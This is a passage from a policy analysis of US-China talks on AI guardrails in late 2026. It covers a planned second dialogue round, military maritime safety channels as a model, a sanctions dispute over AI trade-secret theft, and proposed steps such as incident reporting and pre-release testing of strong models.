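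| "Guardrails", November 2026 | "Minimum" and then "joint" guardrails, according to Trump | No joint text | No known rules |

聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for a second round of the dialogue and had discussed the agenda and the list of participants, both online and in person. As of 4 December, there seems to be no public report that the meeting took place. It may still have taken place, since the September round became public mainly through remarks about the trade talks around it.

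The channels between the two armed forces are an example of a working arrangement. Their officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit to review whether a year of encounters between their ships and aircraft had followed written rules of behaviour. They also chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The same group had met in Hawaii in May, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington at the start of November. These arrangements don't prevent dangerous encounters, but each side knows whom it will meet and which rules they will discuss. Nothing comparable has been made public yet for the AI channel.

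A dispute over theft shows how far the US and Chinese governments are from a common approach. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the sanctions had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The ministry also accused Washington of using its chip and computing rules to suppress Chinese AI. Because each government treats the other as the offender, a shared rule against theft by criminals would have to start with cases in which neither suspects the other.

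These quarrels support MacCarthy and Schonander's view that there is too little trust for a negotiated limit on release. But their gradual approach is slow compared with the technology. Just over four months passed between the Beijing summit and the first round of talks, and in that time Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If the two sides met every two months, they would hold two or three rounds in the four to seven months that open models have recently taken to match closed ones in hacking.

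The governments could shorten the sequence without a treaty. They could add theft to the list of reportable incidents, name the offices at each end of the channel, and compare tests of a strong model while its developer still offers it only as a service, before releasing its weights. None of these steps would oblige either government to hold a model back. In Shenzhen they also agreed to write an action plan on "strategic stability", which could include these steps. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
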